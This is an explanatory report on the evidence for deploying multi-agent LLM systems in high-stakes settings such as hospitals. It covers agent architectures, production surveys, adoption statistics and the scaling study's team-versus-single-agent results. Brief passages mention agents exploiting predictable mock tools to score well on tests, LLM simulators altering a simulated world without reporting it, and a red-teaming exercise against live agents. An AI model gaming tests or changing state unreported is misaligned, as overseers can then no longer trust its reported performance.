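# Moving multi-agent LLM systems from research into high-stakes use

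## Multi-agent LLM systems and high-stakes settings

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of two or more software agents, each running on a large language model (LLM) and each able to affect what the others know or do. One agent might search a database while another checks the findings and a third writes a document from them. Companies sell such systems for research, programming and office work. Hospitals, banks, armed forces, utilities and public agencies are now considering them for tasks in which a mistake can injure someone or cost them their savings. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, and a good deal of it from single agents, so anyone moving a system from the laboratory into a hospital has to judge how well that evidence applies there.

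### The agent loop

An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, receives the result and repeats until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. ("Plans" here means that the model produces text that would count as a plan if a person had written it.) *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness is the software around the model that builds the prompt, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Most of those actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a search, query a database, execute code or change something in another system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the control loop and calls the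 added tools and memory a "scaffold", while van Duijn and colleagues count both as harness.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out formally. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which starts as the task description and grows with every action and result. The model $\pi$ selects an action, the environment $E$ returns an observation, and the harness appends both to the history:

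$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Besides its training, the model has only the history to work from, so a wrong observation at step 3 remains in the input to every later step. The model can also accept only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and when the history exceeds that limit, the harness has to cut something. This is one reason to give an agent memory, a store outside the window that it can write to and read from. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory at the outset so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates anything beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments).

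Plenty of software calls an LLM without being an agent. A script that sends text to a model at fixed points and passes the answers along has no loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) class it as a workflow in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, but add that errors can cascade through workflows too.

### Four arrangements of agents

When a system contains several loops, its designers must decide which agents can send text to which others. The agents may all run on the same model, but they count as separate because each has its own context. Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents and $k$ is the maximum number of steps each may take, so a single agent needs about $k$ model calls.

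| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the results come together | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent with a final aggregator, never with another agent | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | $nk$ |
| Centralised | An orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the answers over $r$ rounds | $rnk$ |
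| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate for $d$ rounds and settle on a consensus | $dnk$ |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with one another | The orchestrator combines the answers after the workers have exchanged messages | $rnk$, plus the workers' exchanges |

An orchestrator and the workers to which it assigns parts of a task are all agents. An agent working alone can see its whole record at each step, as far as the context window allows. All four arrangements give up this single history, because a team has to condense it into messages, and the receiver lacks whatever a message omits. Kim and colleagues chose clean cases to isolate the effect of structure in simulated tasks, and they found that the best arrangement depends heavily on the task.

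Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends an orchestrator as the usual starting point and reports that production systems often combine patterns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the main agent acts as the orchestrator. It writes the code and sends workers to search a large codebase, and each worker returns a summary of what it found. If one worker finds something that matters to another, the finding has to pass through the orchestrator, and details tend to get lost after several such handoffs. Agents can also coordinate without an orchestrator by reading and writing a shared file or database. The system then survives the loss of any one agent, but two agents can keep responding to each other's entries indefinitely unless the designers build in a stopping rule.

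### An invented example: the hospital medicines system

Suppose a hospital runs a medicines system with an orchestrator and three workers. The example and its patient are invented, and any error rates are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.

A doctor types that a patient needs an antibiotic for a urinary infection. The orchestrator gets the patient's allergies, kidney function and current medicines from the record agent. It passes that list to the interaction agent, which checks the proposed antibiotic against a database of drug interactions. It then passes both results to the drafting agent, which writes an order with a drug, a dose, a route and times. Each order takes six internal messages, three assignments and three results, all of which pass through the orchestrator.

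The sequence matters because the interaction agent can check only the medicines that the record agent reports. Say the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect some antibiotics strengthen to the point of dangerous bleeding, and the only trace of it is a scanned letter from another clinic. If the record agent misses the letter, the interaction agent finds no conflict and the drafting agent writes a tidy order. Only one of the four agents has made a mistake. (A plain workflow could do a good part of this job, and whether it needs four agents is a fair question.)

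### From research prototypes to products

The loop in this form is about four years old. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi et al., 2025) traces it to single-agent prototypes such as ReAct, which in 2022 had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Toolformer and Reflexion, which followed in 2023. These systems struggled when a task required them to track context, consult outside memory and choose tools all at once, so researchers turned to teams of agents. In 2023, CAMEL and MetaGPT had agents cooperate in separate roles, while Generative Agents used a group of agents to simulate human behaviour in an artificial world. All of these were research demonstrations, and nobody relied on them for medical treatment or to manage their savings.

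Better training and better harnesses then turned the idea into something companies could sell. Reid and colleagues largely credit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks the model's output and rewards it if it is correct. The method suits programming, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works, but it is a poor fit for law, where only a qualified person can judge the answer. Drug orders are probably closer to law, because a database can confirm that two drugs do not clash, but it may take days to learn whether the prescription was right, if anyone ever does.

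*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which had appeared or received a major agentic update in 2024 or 2025. Thirteen of the 30 automate business processes, twelve are chat applications with tools, and five operate a browser or a computer. The index covers only general-purpose products open to the public, so it offers little evidence about systems that a hospital, for example, builds for itself. It also covers individual agents rather than teams, and Reid and colleagues reported after talking to firms in mid-2026 that few organisations connect agents to one another by design.

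Anthropic's account of its Research feature, a live product with an orchestrator and parallel search workers, describes the problems of turning a prototype into a product. Early versions started 50 workers for a simple query, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the orchestrator gave vague instructions, workers duplicated each other's searches. In long runs, a small early fault could send an agent down a different path. Restarting from the beginning was slow and expensive, so the engineers added checkpoints from which a run could resume. They also could not update every agent at once, because some were always in the middle of a task. Anthropic concluded that the gap between prototype and production "is often wider than anticipated". However, the company is describing its own product, and the stakes are low, since a research assistant that fails mostly leaves its user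 with a bad report.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when an error can cause serious or irreversible harm, often to people who did not choose the system. Such settings have four features: severe harm, irreversible harm, a legal duty on the operator, and risk to third parties. These features depend on how a system is used rather than on the industry. An agent that books a hospital's meeting rooms has none of them to any serious degree, whereas the medicines system has all four.

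The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error would cause. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the same failure mode (a specific way a system can go wrong) may justify very different safeguards in two deployments. If a hypothetical hospital places 2,000 orders a day and the system gets one in a thousand wrong, two patients a day receive a wrong order. A travel company could accept the same error rate and refund affected customers.

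Irreversibility matters more with agents than with chatbots. A chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its answer, as Staufer and colleagues observe, while an agent can do harm directly, which leaves one less chance for somebody to notice the problem. Engineers can sometimes restore software to a saved state, but they cannot do the same for a patient who has swallowed tablets. Similarly, once an agent has committed its owner to a contract with another organisation, or sent that organisation data, the owner cannot undo the act alone and has to rely on cooperation or the courts.

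Doctors and banks owe legal duties to patients and customers, so someone must answer for the result of their work. Handing that work to software does not transfer the duties to the software, and nobody can discipline an agent. The duty also complicates approval, because conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system may do, and no such list exists for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agentic systems never get past the experimental phase for this reason, and that the usual solution is to restrict the agent's permitted actions until an assessor can list them all.

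In high-stakes settings, third parties bear the harm without having had a say in whether the system was used. A consumer who loses a mailbox to a personal agent at least chose to install the agent, even if carelessly. The patient on warfarin did not choose the medicines system, probably does not know it exists, and cannot check its work.

### What a laboratory holds fixed

According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), simulated interaction is cheap and reproducible, and it allows experiments whose side effects would be unacceptable in the real world. But simulations rely on conditions that don't hold on a hospital ward: a fixed mix of tasks, a state that resets, mock tools, and no attackers or bystanders.

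A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule) contains the tasks its makers thought of, in the proportions they chose. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can build other, customer-facing agents, also controls the information they work from. Its makers put every relevant rule either in a document or in a simulated client's instructions, checked the documents for consistency, and scored the results against known answers. They acknowledge that this control made the test less realistic, since real requirements go unwritten or contradict each other. In the medicines example, by contrast, nobody has made sure that the warfarin appears where the record agent will look.

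Resetting the test environment lets every run begin from the same point. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) compares benchmarks on whether they can be reset, and two of them show the trade-off with realism. REAL-bench runs on simulated copies of websites in a self-contained sandbox. WorkArena uses the real ServiceNow platform, a commercial system for office processes, and cannot restore an exact earlier state. A hospital record is never reset, and another doctor may stop a drug after the record agent reads the file but before the drafting agent writes the order.

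Mock tools always respond in the same way, whereas real services limit requests, require logins, change their data formats between versions, and depend on facts outside the test, such as who has a meeting at three. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which describes a system that generates mock services for testing agents, warns that an agent may score well by exploiting this predictability and then fail on real services. Its test set also leaves out delegation between agents, medical work, and financial work.

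Ordinary benchmarks don't include attackers. Some test suites do, but *SpecOps* (2026) points out that these run in text-only or simulated sandboxes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in a setting between a sandbox and the real world. Several agents with email and a shared chat server ran in a live laboratory for two weeks while twenty AI researchers probed them for weaknesses. The researchers were looking for counterexamples. A single counterexample proves that a weakness exists, but this method does not measure how often ordinary use would expose it.

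Bystanders are the hardest part of a test environment to supply. *Memphis* (2026) notes that most agent benchmarks run inside software containers or virtual machines, and instead gives an agent a task whose difficulty lies in managing people in a city. A language model still simulates those people and the rest of the environment, based on the messages and receipts from one real attempt. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such simulators hallucinate and change the state of the simulated world without reporting it.

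Systems with several agents are harder to test than single agents. Each agent's behaviour depends on the messages it has accumulated, so a short test can miss what happens once agents have adapted to one another. The number of possible states also multiplies with every agent added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that evidence on how agents behave towards each other is limited, and warns that some faults may appear only in real use.

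Reid and colleagues responded in 2025 by proposing four stages: simple simulations, sandboxed tests under realistic constraints, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. They also borrowed the safety factor from engineering. If a failure occurs at rate $p$ in simulation, the operator plans for a rate of $p \times n$ in deployment, and $n$ is larger when the simulation is less like the real setting. For the medicines system, a simulated rate of one in a thousand and a factor of five would mean planning for ten wrong orders a day instead of two. Choosing $n$ is still a judgement, so the calculation makes the uncertainty explicit but doesn't reduce it. The extra supervisors in a pilot may also mask coordination failures by catching them, so that the failures show up only after the supervisors leave.

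### Three tiers of governance

Even a system that has passed every stage may later interact with agents that nobody at the hospital has tested. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote an August 2026 framework for the Australian government that sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. The framework is based on published research and conversations with a selection of firms. It helps identify who can prevent or repair a failure, but it does not measure how often failures happen.

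Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's permissions, oversees the whole system and can change any part of it. The medicines system falls into this category, even if an outside vendor supplies the model, because the hospital and the vendor are then jointly running the same agents.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and each controls only its own agents. The medicines system would enter this tier if its drafting agent began sending orders to an agent at an outside pharmacy chain under a joint agreement. The hospital could no longer inspect every agent involved or read all the logs. Even with an agreed data format, the two organisations could misinterpret each other's data. A field marked "authorised" might mean to one organisation that a doctor has signed and to the other that an insurer will pay.

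No single party governs an open environment. Agents interact with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure and should distrust them by default. The interaction agent would enter this tier if it fetched a drug-checking tool from a public registry that nobody vets. The deploying organisation could still restrict what its own agent does there, but it would have no control over the registry or the tool's author.

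An organisation normally enters a tier by deciding where its agents will operate, but it can misjudge which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues caution that a system built for human customers gains an agent its owner does not control as soon as a customer connects one. If the hospital let patients request repeat prescriptions through a website, and some of them sent their own AI assistants to do it, the medicines system would be exchanging messages with agents the hospital does not control, while its safeguards still assumed that a person was making each request.

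## What has reached production so far

The medicines system, in which four agents hand work to one another, is more ambitious than most of what organisations run today. Many agents are in production, meaning that people rely on them in live operation, but most work alone or follow a short fixed sequence with a person nearby. There is less evidence for this than the number of published percentages suggests, and the most detailed study is already a year old.

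### The production study

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and an online survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had a system in full production and six had one in a final pilot. The survey received 306 valid responses, and the main results use the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Dividing 86 by 306 does not give a success rate, because only 111 respondents stated what stage their system had reached. The researchers relied on the builders' descriptions of how the systems worked and did not audit them.

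Among the deployed systems, 68% run for at most ten steps before they need input from a user, and 47% for at most four. About 93% serve people rather than other software, and 74% have people check the output. The most common domains are technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), and one system can belong to several. The domain labels come from keywords that respondents typed in, so "finance" could mean either an agent that sorts expense claims or one that handles customers' money.

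Pan and colleagues asked how many steps could run before the system required user input, which could be an approval, an answer to a question or the next instruction. The 68% figure is therefore evidence that runs are short, but not that anyone checked for mistakes at the end of them. The 74% figure is the share of teams that use human evaluation at all. The paper's abstract describes these teams as depending "primarily" on it, but respondents could tick every method they used, and 52% ticked having a model judge the output. The interviews support something closer to the abstract's claim, because every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the outputs.

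One of the interviewed teams built a system that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order, with some freedom in how it does each one. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the order of steps in advance like this. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent migrated code inside a sandbox with strict automated checks.

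The sample is narrow. Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley summit on agents, a practitioners' meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, and they began the interviews with large technology companies they already knew. People who attend agent summits are probably not typical of people who build software for insurers. Every survey question was optional, and 67 people answered the one about users, 60 the one about steps, and only 31 the one about evaluation, so the 74% represents 23 people. A random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. The survey and interview results also differ on framework use, since 61% of the surveyed systems use a third-party agent framework but only three of the 20 interviewed teams do. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures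 as fixed estimates of prevalence.

Survivorship bias is also a problem, because the study describes systems that reached production. It can't establish that short runs and fixed routes are what got them there. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the data, the typical number of steps went up, and they concluded that teams constrain their agents before release. But it is equally possible that teams never released the less constrained prototypes.

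### Several models do not make several agents

In the same survey, 59% of deployed systems combine more than one model (13 of 22 responses). This is not a count of multi-agent systems, because a single agent can use several models. It can send easy steps to a cheap model and hard steps to an expensive one while keeping one loop and one history. A voice agent needs a speech model alongside the one that handles text. Conversely, all four agents in the medicines system could run on the same model.

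Some teams keep an old model running next to a newer one because upgrades are risky. They have fitted their prompts, tests and harness to the old model's behaviour, and switching everything to the new one can break that setup. Later figures suggest that the problem remains common. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% found it close to a configuration change. A hospital would also have to repeat its safety tests.

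### Connected agents are still rare

Reid and colleagues provide more direct evidence from consultations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Many organisations had several agents, but Reid and colleagues called deliberate coordination "rare" and had yet to see anyone link different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception is coding tools that run an orchestrator with workers, such as Claude Code. Agents also interact without anyone planning it, for instance when two employees' assistants work on the same document or calendar.

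In some customer-facing systems, a router agent receives a query and hands it to a specialist agent. These systems look like teams from the outside, but usually only one agent is active at a time. The router passes on the entire context, so little can get lost in the handoff. The paper's use of "rare" is an informed impression based on consultations with the ten people thanked in its acknowledgements, not a measured rate.

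The data company Databricks has published figures that seem to point the other way. Its 2026 report uses records from more than 20,000 organisations, according to Greenberg's *AI Agents Are Transforming Enterprise AI Adoption*. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026* lists the report's main findings, including that multi-agent systems grew by 327% in four months and that 19% of organisations had deployed agents of any kind. Growth of 327% multiplies the starting number by a little more than four, so multi-agent systems could still be rare. If, hypothetically, 1% of organisations had one at the start, about 4% would have one four months later.

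Research runs can involve far more agents than this. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind gene editing. That could be as much as 20,000 agent-hours, whereas most of the systems in the production study need a user within ten steps. But a database search splits into parts that barely depend on one another, and a false lead mostly just wastes laboratory time. Scientists can also test a candidate before anyone uses it, and as of early October the function of this one was unknown. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quoted a researcher who suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The run is good evidence that a harness can keep hundreds of agents busy, but weak evidence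 about production, because no patient or customer depended on any agent being right.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

Published figures for the share of businesses using agents range from about 1% to 79%. The highest come from companies that sell agents or related services. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reports figures from Genpact, a business-services company. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) uses numbers from CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, and Enterprise DNA summarises a survey by Google Cloud. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the annual survey by McKinsey, a consultancy. The lowest figure comes from a representative telephone survey by the UK government, *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026).

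| Source | Who answered, or whose use counted | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genpact, in EconoTimes | Respondents to Genpact's 2026 survey | Agents in production | 79% |
| CrewAI, in Digital Commerce 360 | 500 senior executives at large enterprises | Already using agents | 65% |
| Google Cloud, in Enterprise DNA | Executives whose organisations already use generative AI | Agents in production | 52% |
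| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents | 40% |
| Databricks, in SaaStr | More than 20,000 organisations, from usage records | Agents deployed | 19% |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 3,500 UK businesses with five or more staff, early 2025 | Using agentic AI | About 1% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in who was surveyed. Google Cloud's 52% is a share of organisations that had already adopted generative AI. CrewAI surveyed senior executives at large companies, who can truthfully answer yes even if they know of only one team with one agent.

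Estimates of how many businesses use AI of any kind vary widely between surveys. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, and it contrasts this with a survey of senior executives that put the figure for UK firms at around 71%. The gap is wider in the United States, where a Federal Reserve comparison (2026) gives 18% of firms in a Census Bureau survey and 78% in a survey of businesses that gives more weight to large employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Census survey had about 117,000 responses from a sample of 1.2 million businesses, and that weighting its results by employment raises the 18% to 32%. So company size accounts for perhaps 14 of the 60 points between the two US surveys, and most of the rest must come from who answered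 and what they were asked.

The rest of the spread in agent figures comes from differences in what was counted as an agent or as use. In Genpact's survey, 79% had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently. The UK interviewers found that very few businesses could explain how agentic AI worked, even among those that had heard the term. Farming, mining, manufacturing and energy firms reported more agentic AI than average, which may reflect a different idea of what an agent is. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single category. Pan and colleagues let respondents decide whether their system was an agent. The survey behind Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) measured complexity rather than the number of agents. According to Arcade, it found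 that 57% of organisations had workflows with several steps, but one agent can carry out any number of steps.

The low UK figure also has problems. It combines two percentages (16% of businesses used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI), it predates most current products, and its sample left out health, education and public administration, where many high-stakes uses would be.

Conversations with companies suggest less progress than the vendor surveys do. In *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*, Gerut (2025) cites a manager at the security company Rubrik who had met executives from 180 companies over four months. About half were still experimenting with prototypes, 25% were turning prototypes into production systems and 13% were scaling them. None had reached full autonomy. Together with McKinsey's 40%, these figures suggest that by late 2026 most large companies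 probably have an agent somewhere, a minority use agents widely, and far fewer have agents that work together.

Differences between sectors are steadier than the totals. AI of any kind is most common in information businesses, professional services and finance, where 50% to 60% of the largest US firms use it. In the UK, the ONS found that 58% of information and communication businesses use AI, compared with 13% in construction. PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution* reports that 31% of technology companies were using or piloting agents in November 2025, as were 25% of services companies and nearly one in five goods producers. The services figure had been 4.3% three months earlier, and such a large jump makes it hard to rely much on any single reading. The ranking does fit the production study, in which technology and finance also lead.

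### Which tasks cross first

None of these studies followed the same systems from prototype to release, so the order in which uses reached production can only be inferred from what is running now and what builders say about it. Programming is furthest ahead, with 31% of the large organisations McKinsey studied scaling coding agents. Research and scheduling assistants for a company's own staff are close behind. Narrow customer-facing jobs come next, such as extracting information from submitted documents, or answering queries from a handbook and declining when it has no answer. Reid and colleagues could not yet say what the viable uses are for flexible, highly autonomous agents that deal with outsiders.

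This order depends mostly on whether someone can check the output. Code is easy to check by running it. When no program can check the output, the tasks that reach production tend to be ones where an expert can judge a result faster than produce it. For example, one system in the production study diagnoses faults in live software and writes a report, and an engineer decides what to do with it. The insurance system is harder to check. Its builders learn of some errors only later, through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval, so they have experts review the cases where a judging model has low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

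This kind of checking is often informal. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on LLMs, though not necessarily agents. Their practices started with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Teams often collected evidence of failures but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model was to blame. In the production study, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set. Informal testing can work much better for tasks with an obvious right answer than for drug orders.

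Tolerance of delay matters because it leaves time for checking. Two thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams don't need answers in real time. Builders told Pan and colleagues that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a coworker. By contrast, two teams run voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation, and speed is their main engineering problem. Delay should matter even more for multi-agent systems because they make extra model calls.

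The evidence on internal users is more mixed than it first appears. Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and interviewed teams said they often start in-house because mistakes cost less there and help is close at hand. But only five of the 20 interview cases serve internal users, while 15 serve people at other companies. What these users more often have in common is that they know the job. A nurse reading an insurance recommendation or an engineer reading a fault report has some chance of noticing that it is wrong, and a member of the public may not. The retailer Lowe's has given its 250,000 store associates an agent with product knowledge, according to Gerut, so that a customer with a plumbing question still hears the answer from a person. (Many of the newer associates aren't tradespeople, so this check is weaker than the nurse's.)

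Companies show little sign of dropping human review soon. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that in August 2026, 56% of organisations deploying autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Differences in who responded probably explain part of this 19-point fall in one month, but the direction fits Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, who found companies such as Adobe and Salesforce moving towards fewer, more targeted deployments.

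On this evidence, the record agent, working alone, is the part of the medicines system most likely to reach production first. It could list a patient's current medicines before a planned admission, when there are hours to spare, and a hospital pharmacist could compare the list with the file. That would catch a wrong dose or a drug the patient stopped taking last year. It would help the patient on warfarin less, because if the agent missed the drug, nothing on the list would prompt the pharmacist to look for the scanned letter.

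## Deciding whether a task needs several agents

If the record agent works well alone, the hospital should decide whether it needs the other three before building them, because every extra agent needs its own prompt, permissions and tests, and every handoff is another place where a detail like the warfarin can be lost. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs, then found that better prompting of a single agent gave equivalent results. Anthropic charges by the token and several agents use more tokens than one, so this advice runs against its commercial interest.

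### The scaling study

In the most systematic comparison so far, Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks ran, so the study covers 260 of the 270 possible configurations. Older summaries give different figures because Kim and colleagues were still reporting 180 configurations in January 2026. The study used only test tasks, with no real users or customers.

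| Benchmark | Task | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, -35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, -19.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, -11% |
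| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | Hybrid, -2.1% | Independent, -14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, -39.1% | Independent, -70.0% |

The changes are relative to one agent's score, so the +80.8% on Finance-Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points. The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was -0.3%, so knowing only that a system has several agents gives almost no information about whether it will do better than one agent.

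The logs show why the finance and crafting results differed so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did necessary work. On the finance questions, workers could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator could then combine their findings.

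Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues report matching compute at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But the match was loose. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and used about three times as many tokens per success. Any difference in compute favoured the teams, so the results where they did worse than one agent are more convincing than those where they did better.

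### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The best team beat one agent on all three benchmarks where one agent scored below 45%, and on only one of the three where it scored higher. Kim and colleagues derived that threshold from a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms. They include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and one agent's score on the same benchmark. Three of the terms matter here:

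$$P = \dots + 0.250\,s + 0.040\,a - 0.236\,s\,a + \dots$$

Here $P$ is the predicted success rate, $s$ is one agent's score and $a$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. The researchers rescaled $s$ and $a$ so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. Raising $a$ by one unit changes $P$ by $0.040 - 0.236\,s$, which reaches zero at $s = 0.17$, a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, adding agents lowers the predicted success rate.

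The threshold's location is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from -0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the crossing anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, so they shouldn't be treated as 260 separate pieces of evidence. After Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term with coefficient -0.236 was no longer statistically significant (p rose from 0.004 to 0.105). The term with coefficient 0.250 remained significant, and they count that as support for the threshold, but it mostly shows that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents, and the crossing depends on the other two coefficients.

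The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit. A much simpler version, with only model capability, tool count and number of agents, reaches 0.360. Yet the full equation picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. It can do this even if all its predicted success rates are well off, because it only needs to put the arrangements in the right order.

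Those held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the equation would choose for a hospital. On BrowseComp-Plus, the equation ranked the hybrid arrangement first for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but the hybrid was not the best for any of them. The threshold did better in a separate check, giving the right direction for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs, though each pair had only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems right.

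Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the threshold in a setting much closer to the medicines system. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company under a written policy, and could change records. In the team version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the changes and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. In the main comparison, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 pairings of model and company and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower. In two pairings, a single agent scored clearly below 45%, so according to the threshold, a team should have helped, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

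Some of that loss comes from a design flaw that Yang and Shi disclose. The orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database agent's tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. The team of agents also ran under a spending cap. In a smaller test without the cap, it at best matched a single agent, while using 5.5 times the output tokens. A better team might have won, but this one divided the work in a way that looked sensible and still did much worse than a single agent.

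The team of agents did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which is the more worrying result for a hospital. The policy advisor could only advise. Yang and Shi sketched a version with a veto but did not test it.

### What the amplification figures measure

The scaling study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The first figure does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes.

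Kim and colleagues calculate two factors. The trace-level factor, which gives the 17.2 and the 4.4, is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause inside a run, based on the tokens in its log. The task-level factor compares final results:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks one agent fails}}$$

They estimate the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates give similar or smaller values. A single agent fails 53.4% of tasks, compared with 63.0% for independent teams (a factor of 1.18) and 53.7% for centralised teams (1.01). Most errors within a run evidently never reach the final answer, or reach it only in runs that would have failed anyway. In the regression, trace-level amplification had no detectable effect on success by itself (p = 0.658), but it did in combination with the single-agent score.

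The difference matters for safety planning. If one agent gets one in a thousand orders wrong at the hypothetical hospital with 2,000 orders a day, it makes two errors daily. Multiplying those by 17.2 gives 34, while using the task-level factor for independent agents gives 2.4. Even 2.4 is a doubtful estimate, because the factor comes from tasks that agents failed about half the time, and nobody knows whether it holds when failures are rare.

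### The Mount Sinai load test

A test at the Mount Sinai health system in New York seems to strongly support using several agents. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models batches of 5 to 80 clinical tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool.

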